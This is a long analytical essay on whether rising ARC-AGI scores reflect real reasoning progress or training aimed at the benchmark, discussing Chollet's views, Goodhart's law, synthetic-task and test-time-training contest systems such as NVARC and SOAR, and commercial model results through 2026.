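In the 2024 interview *Francois Chollet*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether a language model scoring 80 percent on ARC within a year would mean the field was on track to general intelligence. Chollet doubted that a model would reach that score on ARC, which then had only one version, ARC-AGI-1. If one did, he said, one would have to look at how. A model trained on millions or billions of similar puzzles could rely on overlap between its practice and the test, and "with enough scale, you can always cheat." He said this could be done by making hundreds of thousands of tasks by hand, then using programs to multiply them into hundreds of millions.

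Chollet raised this objection before the scores went up, so it isn't fair to call it an excuse invented afterward. The objection is also stronger because it doesn't apply to every possible high score. Chollet said he would be impressed by 80 percent from a model whose training did not try to anticipate the test. Asked whether a model that solved ARC would mean that general intelligence was on the way, he answered "Quite possibly, yes", with that condition. He considered it legitimate to let a model run code and to train it on enough ARC-like material to teach the elementary notions behind the tasks, though he thought tens of millions of tasks were far more than necessary for this. However, outsiders can't check whether a commercial model's training tried to anticipate the test.

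The same interview contains evidence that practice alone may not be enough. The best-known language-model entry at the time, by Jack Cole, used a small model with 240 million weights and scored about 35 percent. According to Chollet, it had trained on millions of generated ARC tasks but would have scored only 1 or 2 percent without test-time training, which means fine-tuning the model on the examples of the single puzzle it is about to answer. If his figures are right, the model could solve few new puzzles from practice alone and had to adapt what it had learned to each one. A model thousands of times larger might retain more from the same practice, so the result does not show how much practice alone could raise a commercial system's score.

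### Which benchmarks are cheap to target

The cost of coverage depends on the kind of task. If each attempt costs a, each check costs c, and the model succeeds with probability p, then a correct solution costs (a + c) / p on average, excluding the cost of writing the task.

The prices in this example are invented, and the model is assumed to succeed one time in four. If a grid puzzle costs 10 cents to attempt and almost nothing to check, each correct solution costs 40 cents. Three million correct solutions, the number that covered 95 percent of the rule pairs above, then cost 1.2 million dollars. If a long programming job costs 5 dollars to attempt and 1 dollar to check, each correct solution costs 24 dollars, and three million cost 72 million dollars. If an essay costs 10 cents to write and 20 dollars of an expert's time to mark, the total for three million is about 241 million dollars.

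Checkable answers keep c low, and short tasks keep a low. There is also less to practise when tasks require little world knowledge. A medical examination may cover thousands of drugs, and practising questions about one helps little with the next. ARC tasks use a limited stock of ideas, such as symmetry, containment and counting up to about ten. Chollet restricted them in this way so that people and machines could compete on equal terms, but the restriction also reduced the practice needed to cover the tasks.

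Chollet partly anticipated this danger in 2019, when he recommended that benchmarks avoid tasks for which developers can generate new data at will. He described ARC as meeting that condition. People wrote most of its tasks by hand, so there was no single program that generated them all for a developer to reconstruct. This was a reasonable defence while writing a new puzzle took human ingenuity, but it became much weaker once language models could invent rules and write programs to generate puzzles from them.

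### Goodhart's law

The popular version of Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing for a proxy can destroy its relationship with the goal behind it. A reasoning benchmark's score is a proxy for the goal of general reasoning.

The **regressional** effect arises because a score is partly ability and partly luck, so whoever picks the highest score also picks good luck. Suppose a laboratory has ten versions of a model, each with an independent 50 percent chance of solving any given task. On a test of 120 tasks, the best of the ten will score about 57 percent on average, though none is better than the rest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial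 agents, treats it as the easiest of the four to correct, because one can estimate the luck and subtract it. The effect is far too small to explain a rise from 3 to 54 percent.

The **extremal** problem is that a relationship that holds over the ordinary range may fail outside it. Among models with no special preparation, those that reason better may well score higher on ARC. But this is weak evidence about a model that has practised on a million ARC tasks, because people observed the relationship only in models without such practice.

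In the **causal** case, somebody intervenes on one of the causes of the score. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated results. The teacher trains the students in test-taking, which helps on both tests. Because the students now differ less in that skill, a student's result on one test probably predicts the other less well. Yet the students may be better off, since both scores can rise. A teacher who alters the grades also breaks the relationship between the results, but the students learn nothing. Contamination resembles altering the grades, while practice on a task family could resemble the lessons in test-taking if it teaches something that other tasks also require.

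In the **adversarial** case, a second party with its own aims responds to the measure. The standard example is a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. The ARC Prize Foundation wants to know how well models reason, while a company that sells models wants a high score to publish. Their aims conflict only where practising on ARC is an easier way to raise the score than improving the model's reasoning. That gives companies a motive, but it isn't evidence that any of them acted on it.

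Chollet observed in 2019 that winning entries on Kaggle, which later hosted the ARC contests, were often too specialized to work on real versions of the same problem. He still planned public contests for ARC, partly because entrants competing for prize money would quickly find any shortcut.

Goodhart's law does not imply that practice harms general reasoning. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often there are very large gaps between the measure and the goal. A model that improves on ARC and stays the same elsewhere would be an example of the weak form. Its score would overstate its reasoning, but the practice would have done no harm beyond the resources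 it used.

### People practise too

Children spend years on drills in arithmetic and algebra, and Patel argued that when a child can solve any algebra problem, we say the child has learned algebra, not memorized it. He asked Chollet why we should use a different word for a model that gets there by the same means. Chollet conceded much of this, calling most of what people learn in school memorization and saying that reasoning needs stored pieces to work with. He also said that people can train for IQ tests and improve, which was one of his reasons for designing ARC.

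The comparison with school leaves out the quantity of practice. A pupil may work through thousands of algebra problems, not millions, and most people can solve ARC puzzles without practising on any. By Chollet's definition, a measure of intelligence should capture this difference in efficiency. But inefficient learning can still produce general knowledge, so the amount of practice alone does not show what a model has learned.

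Varied practice can also be expected to teach general methods, because a model has a limited number of weights. Storing answers for a million pairs of rules separately would take a million entries, while storing the 1,000 rules and one method for combining them would take 1,001. The more pairs the model has to practise, the greater the advantage of storing the method. Patel pointed to grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and, after much more training, begins to solve new ones. Chollet explained this as compression and agreed that it "absolutely leads to generalization". He also agreed that language models generalize to some degree, because they have to store reusable pieces.

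Chollet and Patel disagreed about how far this goes. Chollet held that a network trained in the usual way can generalize only locally, to tasks similar to those it trained on, and that broader generalization requires a search through possible programs. Patel asked why a larger model could not keep progressing to more general methods. Neither had an experiment that could settle the question. Chollet has since shifted his position somewhat. In their report on the 2025 competition, he and his colleagues credit models that write reasoning chains with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to deal with unfamiliar tasks. They say they cannot measure how much overfitting also helps these models on ARC.

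A high score on two-rule tasks is stronger evidence that a model combines rules when its practice covered few of the possible pairs. A model that has practised on 3,000 two-rule tasks has seen 0.3 percent of the pairs. If it then solves 80 percent of new two-rule tasks, it must be combining rules, because it has hardly any pairs to recall. After practice on 3 million tasks, the model has seen 95 percent of the pairs, and the same score could come from recall, combination or both. To distinguish these, researchers have to test the model on tasks that its practice did not cover, and some have measured such transfer in controlled experiments.

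### Weighing a score by Bayes' rule

To update the odds of one explanation against another, Bayes' rule multiplies them by the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

A jump in a model's score on a reasoning benchmark could come entirely from general progress or entirely from training aimed at the test.

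| Evidence | Probability under general progress | Probability under targeting | Shift in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark score jumps | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 times towards targeting |
| The model also gains on an unrelated new test | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 times towards general progress |
| The model does not gain on that test | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.25 times towards targeting |

If targeting and general progress start out as equally likely explanations, the jump in the score raises the probability of targeting only from 50 to 60 percent, because both explanations predict a jump. A gain on an unrelated test would then raise the probability of general progress to 80 percent, while no gain would raise the probability of targeting to 77 percent.

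The second test provides evidence this strong only if nobody prepared for it. If the laboratory had also practised on that kind of task, a gain might have a probability of 0.5 under targeting instead of 0.1, and would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.2.

A laboratory can also make general progress and target the benchmark at the same time. Suppose that under this third explanation the jump has a probability of 0.95 and the gain on the unrelated test has a probability of 0.6, and that all three explanations start at one third. After both results, the probability is 35 percent for general progress alone, 9 percent for targeting alone and 56 percent for the combination. The total probability that the model made general progress rises from 67 to 91 percent, while the total probability that the laboratory targeted the benchmark falls from 67 to 65 percent.

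## Open systems built for ARC: what synthetic tasks added

Teams in the yearly ARC Prize competition openly train their systems for ARC tasks. Under the rules on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, a team in line for a prize must publish its solution or leave the contest. Other people can therefore rebuild the winning systems, change one part and measure the difference, which outsiders can't do with the training of a company's commercial model.

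The contest also limits what a system can do during the test. According to Nguyen and Trinh, an entry runs without internet access on four graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and has at most twelve hours for 240 hidden tasks. That comes to 12 minutes of one processor's time per task. Developers have to teach a system beforehand whatever it cannot work out in that time. There are few public tasks to train on, so most leading teams have generated more.

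### Practice sets before ARC-AGI-2

In 2024, Michael Hodel released RE-ARC, a set of hand-written generators for the known rules of ARC-AGI-1. Li and colleagues extended this approach the same year with BARC, in which they gave a language model seed programs and asked it to write new generators.

A generator of this kind provides two sorts of training material, and BARC used both. A model trained on the generator's code can learn to write programs that solve puzzles, which is called induction. A model trained on the grids it draws can learn to write the answer grid directly, which is called transduction. For the task with the grey bars, an induction model would write code that finds the longer bar and repaints it, while a transduction model would write out the 25 digits of the answer. One can test the code on the example pairs before trusting it, which isn't possible with the digits. But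 transduction doesn't require a rule that is easy to put into code.

The ARChitects, who won the 2024 competition, used transduction. They fine-tuned a language model to write grids as text and scored 53.5 percent on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Nguyen and Trinh note that the highest-scoring systems of both 2024 and 2025 had trained on generated tasks, but Chollet and colleagues credit those top scores to test-time training. The winners used both, so their scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

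### How test-time training works

Test-time training turns the few examples in a single puzzle into a small training set. In the form that the ARChitects and their successors use, it goes roughly like this:

1. Set aside one example pair and treat it as a question, with the remaining pairs as its examples. Do the same for every other pair.
2. Make many versions of these practice questions by rotating, mirroring and recolouring their grids.
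3. Fine-tune the model briefly on all the versions.
4. Let the adjusted model propose several answers to the real test input.
5. Rank the proposals and submit the best two.
6. Go back to the original weights before starting the next puzzle.

The task with the grey bars has two example pairs, so it yields two practice questions. One question gives the model the first pair, in which the lower bar turns red, and asks for the output of the second, in which the upper bar changes. "Paint the lower bar" gives the wrong grid there, so training pushes the model towards "paint the longer bar". Rotating the grids by 90 degrees in step 2 makes the bars vertical, as they are in the test grid, so the model also trains on the arrangement where a program that looks for horizontal runs fails.

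Adjusting every weight of a large model for every puzzle would take too much time and memory. NVARC, the winning system of 2025, used a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation. It leaves each large matrix of weights W as it is and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to W:

```
W′ = W + B·A          W is d × d,   B is d × r,   A is r × d
```

NVARC set the rank r to 256. For a weight matrix W with d = 2,560, B and A together hold 1.3 million numbers, a fifth of the 6.6 million in W. Deleting B and A restores the original model.

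In step 4, the ARChitects use a depth-first search. The probability of a grid is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it can only fall as the model adds cells. Once an unfinished grid's probability drops below a chosen cut-off, the search can discard it without missing any finished grid above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 10 percent, at most ten finished grids can remain, because the probabilities of all possible grids add up to at most 1.

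The ranking in step 5 uses the fact that a correct answer stays correct when one turns the whole puzzle on its side. The system shows the model each proposal y in several orientations and recolourings g and combines the probabilities, for instance by adding their logarithms:

```
score(y) = Σ over g of  log pθ( g(y) | g(puzzle) )
```

Suppose one proposal has a probability of 0.6 upright but 0.05 after a quarter turn, and another has 0.3 in both orientations. The products are 0.03 and 0.09, so the second ranks higher despite its lower probability when upright.

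Test-time training uses only the examples in the puzzle, so it is closer than training before the test to what Chollet means by acquiring a skill. The leading teams, however, combine the two. Jack Cole's entry could solve few puzzles without test-time training, but it was also trained on generated tasks beforehand.

### NVARC, the winner in 2025

Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of the chip company NVIDIA built NVARC by training the ARChitects' 2024 design on far more synthetic tasks. They placed first among 1,455 teams, scoring 24.03 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. The ARChitects came second with 16.53 percent, and a team called MindsAI came third with 12.64 percent, also using test-time training.

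NVARC's core is a version of the open language model Qwen3 with at most 4 billion weights, which writes answer grids directly. According to NVIDIA, the team generated its puzzles in stages with open-weight models. The team did this offline, so it did not count towards the time limit for an entry's run. Nguyen and Trinh put the training set at 3.26 million samples. The set also drew on RE-ARC and two smaller hand-made collections, ConceptARC and MINI-ARC. The samples include altered copies of the same puzzles, so the number of distinct rules was much smaller, and that number determines how much of a task family the practice covers.

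One comparison gives a rough idea of how much the additional practice helped. By August 2025, the ARChitects had reached 16.94 percent on the competition's public leaderboard with their older design, which NVARC builds on, before they switched to a different kind of model. NVARC reported 27.64 percent on hidden tasks that year, almost 11 points more. Chollet and colleagues single out synthetic puzzles as the difference when they describe NVARC. But the two teams may also have used different base models and settings, NVARC had until November to improve, and the ARChitects' system also used generated tasks. The gap therefore reflects several changes together and doesn't isolate the effect of the synthetic puzzles.

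### What more synthetic tasks added to NVARC

In a cleaner test, Nguyen and Trinh trained the released NVARC model further on different material and submitted the results for scoring on the semi-private tasks.

| Further training | Semi-private score |
|---|---|
| None (released model) | 28.96, mean of repeated runs |
| 1,920 records of real ARC tasks | 31.72, mean |
| The same, with better use of the four processors | 33.06, mean of five runs |
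| The real tasks plus 95,993 synthetic ones, each in two versions | 28.61 |

Further training on real tasks raised the score by almost 3 points. Adding a much larger number of synthetic tasks did not help, and using the resulting model alongside the one trained on real tasks didn't raise the average either. Scores from identical runs of this system have a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so the score of 28.61 with synthetic tasks is too close to the 31.72 without them to prove that they did harm, though it makes a large benefit unlikely.

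This happened even though the tasks were varied. Nguyen and Trinh had built 12,000 rules that all behave differently, whereas the practice set that failed in their earlier experiment came from 72 programs. They had also checked each task for shortcuts and competing interpretations. But the tasks did not look much like ARC. The output grid has the same shape as the input in 69.8 percent of the pairs in the public evaluation set, compared with 10.2 percent in the synthetic set. The typical synthetic input had 750 cells, about twice as many as a real one. Every synthetic grid also had a key of ten coloured cells in its border showing which colour plays which role. Practice in reading such a key is of little use on puzzles without one. Thousands of distinct rules may therefore cover very little of the range of puzzles that the test draws on.

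The released NVARC model had already trained on millions of synthetic samples, so Nguyen and Trinh measured only what another batch of a different kind adds. The first batch may have brought most of the available gain. Measuring what the original puzzles contributed to NVARC would require retraining the model without them and leaving everything else the same.

### SOAR, a loop that learns from its own programs

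A team can also run the loop of solving, checking and training without writing a generator. This approach started from a method by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had GPT-4o, a commercial OpenAI model, write Python programs for ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. According to Trelis in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, he kept the programs that reproduced all of a puzzle's examples, had the model repair some of the others, and reached about 50 percent. The method needed thousands of programs per puzzle. Each doubling of that number raised its success rate by about the same small amount, until the rate levelled off.

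Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer built SOAR (2025) to make the model itself better at this search, so it needs fewer attempts. SOAR samples and repairs programs in the same way, fine-tunes an open model on the record of the search, then searches again with the improved model. It needs no human-written solutions and no special programming language for grids.

SOAR can also learn from failed programs, because a program that is wrong for one puzzle is right for another. For example, a program that paints the lower of two grey bars fails if the upper bar should change in the second example pair. Replacing the official outputs with the grids the program produces creates a new, consistent puzzle, "paint the lower bar", with a correct solution attached. Every failed search therefore yields synthetic tasks with almost no extra computation. Many will be dull or odd, since nobody designed them, but they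 stay close to real ARC puzzles because they keep the real input grids.

Chollet and colleagues write that SOAR improved the results of open systems on ARC-AGI-1 "by up to 52%". The figure is more likely the share of tasks that the best version solved than a gain over some starting point. The summary on ARC Prize's page of winners leaves out the "by", which fits this reading. A score of 52 percent would be about what Greenblatt got from GPT-4o, but with open models. It would not show how much of the score came from fine-tuning, since the models could already solve some tasks by search before fine-tuning.

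A program can reproduce every example in a puzzle and still fail on the test input. A loop that trains on programs that reproduce the examples therefore also rewards rules that fit two or three pairs by chance. This will happen more often in puzzles with fewer pairs.

### Systems that use little outside data

Several small systems solve some ARC tasks without synthetic rules or a pretrained language model. The simplest is CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu. Its 76,000 weights start at random values for each puzzle, and it trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. Training searches for the shortest description of the puzzle, because a short rule that explains the examples is probably the intended one. CompressARC solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and scored 4 percent on ARC-AGI-2. These results cannot come from practice on other puzzles,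 since it had none, but Liao and Gu did design the network with ARC grids in mind.

The Tiny Recursive Model by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau has 7 million weights. It starts from a provisional answer and improves it in up to 16 steps. In each step, it updates a set of internal notes several times, using the question and the current answer, then uses the notes to revise the answer. It scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

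Models trained on little outside data can still get a lot of practice. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure for testing models of this type. Developers rotate, mirror and recolour each puzzle to make 1,000 versions of it, so the 1,000 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-2 alone would give a million. Developers also add the example pairs from the test puzzles to the training data, which the rules allow because the answers to the test inputs are left out. But this means the model has trained on the same puzzles it must solve, and it has to train again for each new set.

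Others have since improved on these results with small transformers, the type of network used in ordinary language models. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained one from scratch in an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card, again including the evaluation puzzles' examples in the training data. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million weights that took a little over four hours to train and test. It represents each cell's row and column, whereas a standard language model receives only a string of digits.

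| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-2 score as a share of the ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% | 20% |
| Vakde | 44% | 7% | 16% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% | 18% |
| Cognizant | 76% | 17% | 22% |

All four systems score about four fifths lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. This would be expected if they learn single rules from the public puzzles but have trouble combining them, although ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are also harder in other ways. Cognizant raised its ARC-AGI-2 score to about 22 percent by combining eight models. That is not far below NVARC's score, but the comparison favors Cognizant's smaller system if its score, like its ARC-AGI-1 result, came from public tasks that its developers could study.

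*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a system without a neural network that searches for short programs using built-in detectors for elementary patterns. It scored 13.33 percent on the public evaluation tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each. By Chollet's standard, the detectors are knowledge that the developers supplied, much like the grid operations in the program that won in 2020, and this is partly why AlexNot needed no practice. When Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the system scored 31.53 percent on the competition leaderboard, between 2 and 3 points above the average that Nguyen and Trinh measured for NVARC alone. Because the spread between runs is almost 2 points, this is only weak evidence of an improvement.

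It seems that a specialist system can reach between 10 and 20 percent on ARC-AGI-2 without synthetic rules. Practice on such rules may account for some of NVARC's gain from there to 24 percent. That gain is an advantage in a contest, but it is small compared with the improvement still needed to solve the benchmark.

### The 2026 competition

The ARC Prize Foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. The best system solved 91.25 percent of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, almost four times the previous year's winning score. It came from Yi-Chia Chen, a researcher supported by Simon Frieder and his Fields Model Initiative, a non-profit project in Vienna. According to the initiative's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (Gerer, 2026), 3,543 teams took part and four passed the 85 percent required for the Foundation's Grand Prize. Tufa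 Labs came second, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

Chen and Frieder have published their method and code, but the press release mentions only that the system used open-source AI and ran offline. It is therefore unclear from the release whether synthetic tasks, a search over programs or test-time training contributed most. Faisal credits "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation" for progress in 2026, but he is writing about the skills that the successor benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is meant to test. In January, Chollet and colleagues had predicted that reaching the Grand Prize score was now mainly a matter of engineering. The result supports their view that the score was within reach.

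Nguyen and Trinh entered the same contest and describe their work in detail. They tried several models, and their account shows what changed their score. It can't explain the winners' scores, which were well above Nguyen and Trinh's best result of 56.67 percent on the semi-private tasks.

| Model | How they prepared it | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 4 billion weights | Further training on real ARC tasks | 33.06 |
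| Qwen3.8-27B, 27 billion weights | Fine-tuning on 1,036 of its own verified reasoning chains, and a new answering procedure | 44.03 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 125 billion weights | Removal of less useful parts, and a tool for checking programs | 56.67 |

The middle row is a case of the verified fine-tuning loop, but Nguyen and Trinh attribute most of the gain over Qwen3.8-27B's starting score of 26.81 percent to the answering procedure. The processors can generate about 62,000 tokens per test input in twelve hours, enough for one long attempt but not for two. Nguyen and Trinh therefore capped the length of the reasoning and made sure that every input got its long first attempt before any got a second. After each answer, the model also wrote a program for the puzzle, which the system checked on the examples and could use for the second attempt. The Foundation had measured 42.4 percent for the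 original model without the time limit. The prepared system did about as well within twelve hours, so most of the preparation went into getting the model to do faster what it could already do.

The largest model consists mostly of separate blocks of weights called experts, 512 in each layer, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Nguyen and Trinh reduced this to 296 per layer, partly by recording which experts the router chose on ARC training tasks and dropping the least used. This and a more compact storage format freed enough memory for the system to hold 3.6 times as much text at once, so it could work on more puzzles in parallel. Using ARC tasks this way also targets the benchmark, but it helped fit a strong general model onto small hardware without teaching the model anything about puzzles.

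Across the three models, the score rose with the strength of the underlying general model, while synthetic ARC practice added little that Nguyen and Trinh could measure. Faisal mentions a result that points the other way, from a model with only 76 million weights and no general model underneath. It was trained from scratch and scored 35.69 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in 2026, more than any version of NVARC. But "from scratch" means only that the weights started at random, so the model may still have been trained on many synthetic puzzles.

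Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, publishes their weights, but the weights don't reveal what the models trained on. If the training data included puzzles like those in ARC, part of Qwen3.8's apparent general strength comes from practice on such puzzles, and the contestants inherited that benefit without knowing. Their experiments can separate what they added from what the model could already do, but can't show where that earlier ability came from. This was less of a problem in the contests of 2024 and 2025.

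This gap is wider for companies that publish neither weights nor data. NVARC shows that a small team can prepare millions of ARC-like training samples, so neither cost nor difficulty would have stopped a large laboratory from doing the same, but it does not show that any did. Results from a model with 4 billion weights also do not establish the size of the effect in a far larger one, which might gain more from the same puzzles or hardly need them.

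## Commercial models on ARC-AGI-2: what their scores and reasoning show

With commercial models, outsiders have to rely on the scores and on whatever reasoning and statements about training the companies let them see.

In April 2025, a month after ARC-AGI-2 came out, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 2.9 percent on the semi-private tasks. In November 2026, the best model in ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list of its test results, scored 95.8 percent. The 2025 figures in between come from ARC Prize's comparison of reasoning models and its year-end review (2025).

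| Date | Model | Score | Cost per task | Who published the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 (medium effort) | 2.9% | $2.52 | ARC Prize |
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 | ARC Prize |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | ARC Prize |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | Not given | Google |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | Not given | ARC Prize |
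| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | Not given | ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | Not given | ARC Prize |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | Not given | ARC Prize |

Anthropic makes the Claude models, Google makes Gemini, and OpenAI makes the rest. ARC Prize lists one score for each of the last three, although OpenAI offers each in several versions. The strongest version of GPT-6 is Astra.

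The three models with known prices each cost about two dollars a task. So did GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, which scored 52.9 percent at $1.90 a task in December 2025, according to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. The best score therefore rose by 50 points in eight months at a steady price, so higher spending per task can't explain the rise. However, two dollars bought more computation by the end of the year. In April, o3 cost $2.52 a task at its medium setting, while in June ARC Prize listed o3's high setting at 83 cents.

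### One year against five

ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years and ARC-AGI-2 little more than one, although the newer tasks are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people need about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task and about 30 for an ARC-AGI-1 task. Laboratories may have prepared for ARC-AGI-2, but its shorter life does not prove that they did.

But language models made nearly all of their five years' progress on ARC-AGI-1 within one year, once OpenAI had trained models to write long reasoning chains before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that language models took four years to get from 0 percent, with GPT-3 in 2020, to 5 percent, with GPT-4o in 2024. Simple program search could already reach up to 50 percent in those years. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 75.7 percent.

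ARC-AGI-2 appeared three months after that. Scores on it rose from 3 to 85 percent in ten months, about the same pace. The method that raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 did not exist for most of that benchmark's life but was already available when ARC-AGI-2 was released, so comparing one year with five gives little evidence about the effect of targeting. The fast part of the ARC-AGI-1 curve may also reflect targeting, since OpenAI had trained that early version of o3 on ARC puzzles.

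### Differences between models of the same year

ARC Prize lists 38 entries from June to November 2026, with ARC-AGI-2 scores from 1.9 to 95.8 percent. Eleven entries reach 90 percent, all from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The lowest score belongs to Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which NVIDIA released in the autumn of 2026, so a recent model can still do badly on ARC-AGI-2. Two NVIDIA employees had won the 2025 contest with NVARC and its millions of synthetic samples, so the company had plenty of ARC practice material, but the model's score shows no sign of a benefit from it. The list doesn't give the model's size or how long it could reason, and either might explain the low score.

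Some scores rose quickly within a single product line. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.4 percent on 21 July 2026, and 3.7 Flash scored 84.6 percent on 13 August. On ARC-AGI-1, the same two models were only four points apart. Adding ARC-like puzzles to the last stage of training could explain a gain of 24 points in 23 days, but so could a longer allowance for reasoning or a better round of general reinforcement learning that had been in preparation for months.

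DeepSeek has at least partly explained its newer model's gains, which it credits to synthetic programming and software tasks. V4 Flash scored 61.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in July, and V4.1 Flash scored 72.9 percent in September. If training on those tasks also explains this 11.5-point rise, practice on other kinds of work carried over to grid puzzles. But DeepSeek was not writing about ARC in particular, and its training may have included puzzles that it did not describe.

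A leak of the semi-private tasks isn't needed to explain high scores, though it could also produce them, since the Foundation has sent the same 120 tasks to one company after another. The winning entry in the 2026 contest scored above 90 percent offline, using open-source AI whose makers had never received the private tasks.

### What the Foundation claims

The ARC Prize Foundation claims in three of its texts that commercial models have gained from practice on ARC-like tasks. In December 2025, it added that it could not tell whether this was intentional. It argues that the models' new ability to reason makes this kind of overfitting possible, because a model that has trained on similar puzzles needs only a little more reasoning to solve a new one.

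The explanation became more specific over the next few months, but the published evidence did not grow. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues still referred generally to substantial training on public data from the field. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* pointed to the verified fine-tuning loop and to tasks "possibly" generated for this purpose. All three texts rely on the same line of reasoning from one Google model.

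None of the three gives an estimate of how many points the practice adds. *ARC-AGI-3* treats the scores as inflated in one passage, but in its account of what the older benchmarks achieved, it says that modern models "excel at reasoning" and that progress on ARC-AGI-2 corroborates this. The two views are compatible if practice explains part of the rise in scores and better reasoning explains the rest. The Foundation also has an interest in both views, since it wants credit for a benchmark that detected real progress and needs a reason to replace it.

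### A colour code that was missing from the prompt

The line comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons at greater length. The Foundation gave it puzzles as grids of digits, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." In the colour scheme that ARC uses to display its puzzles, 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

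This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because a model that matched ten colours to ten digits at random would get these two right one time in 90. The model also does not seem to have used the most familiar numbering of colours in computing, the one for text terminals, in which 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. The Foundation's conclusion that ARC data are "well represented" in the model seems right, at least in the sense that its training included ARC and it recognized the format from the digits alone.

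The model's use of the colour names doesn't show that Google trained it on millions of generated puzzles. The puzzle files contain only digits, so a model could practise on any number of them without learning that 3 is green. It has to get the colour names from text or images in which people or other models discuss the puzzles in colour. Such material has been appearing online since 2019 in papers, code, contest write-ups and forum threads, and a company that collects text from the web will pick it up without trying. A laboratory running the loop might also produce it, if the model that writes the reasoning chains already knows the colours and mentions them.

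A model could therefore use the right colours whether it had only read about ARC or had practised on a million puzzles, so the colours are only weak evidence of which it did.

The evidence is also narrow. The Foundation suspects frontier reasoning models in general but quotes only one, and it doesn't say how often that model named the colours or whether other companies' models do the same. The quote was already in print in December 2025, so it comes from an earlier test than the 84.6 percent score Google announced in February. Google hasn't disclosed what it changed between the two.

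### Two versions of o3

Two versions of OpenAI's o3 come closest to a comparison of a commercial model with and without ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in its training. OpenAI presented an early version, o3-preview, in December 2024 and told the Foundation that it had trained the model on 75 percent of the public training set, or 300 tasks. The version it released in April 2025, which OpenAI said it had not trained directly on ARC tasks, scored much lower.

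| | o3-preview | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 score with less computation | 75.7% (6 samples per task) | 41% (low effort) |
| ARC-AGI-1 score with more computation | 87.5% (1,024 samples per task) | 53% (medium effort) |
| ARC tasks in training | 75% of the public training set | None directly |
| Input | Text | Text and images |

Leaving out the ARC puzzles may not explain the whole drop of more than 20 points, because the training data are only one of five differences that ARC Prize lists between the two versions. The released o3 is a different model, which OpenAI had also fine-tuned for chat and commercial products. It accepts images as well as text. The Decoder adds that it is smaller overall.

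Computation is the most serious of the other differences, because OpenAI said that the released model could not use as much of it as the preview. In its low-compute setting, o3-preview generated about 335,000 tokens per task across six samples. In its high-compute setting it generated about 57 million, and its score rose by 12 points. The released model also gained 12 points between low and medium effort. Two gains of that size would cover the gap between 53 and 75.7 percent without any contribution from training on ARC puzzles. The released model also returned no answer for seven of the 100 tasks at medium effort, which ARC Prize counted as wrong, so a few points of the gap may reflect a technical fault.

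The compute and the training data changed together, so these results don't show that the puzzles were useless. Testing a version of o3-preview trained without the ARC tasks would have separated the two effects. In its report on the preview, ARC Prize noted that it had "not yet tested the ARC-untrained model." It revised the prices on that page a year later but left that sentence unchanged.

Even a clean comparison would have measured only the effect of training on a few hundred official puzzles, far fewer than the millions that can be generated. If ARC-AGI-1 had 1,000 equally common rules and one rule per puzzle, 300 puzzles would cover about 26 percent of the rules. A model can learn more from a puzzle by attempting it many times during reinforcement learning, but it can't practise rules that none of its training puzzles use.

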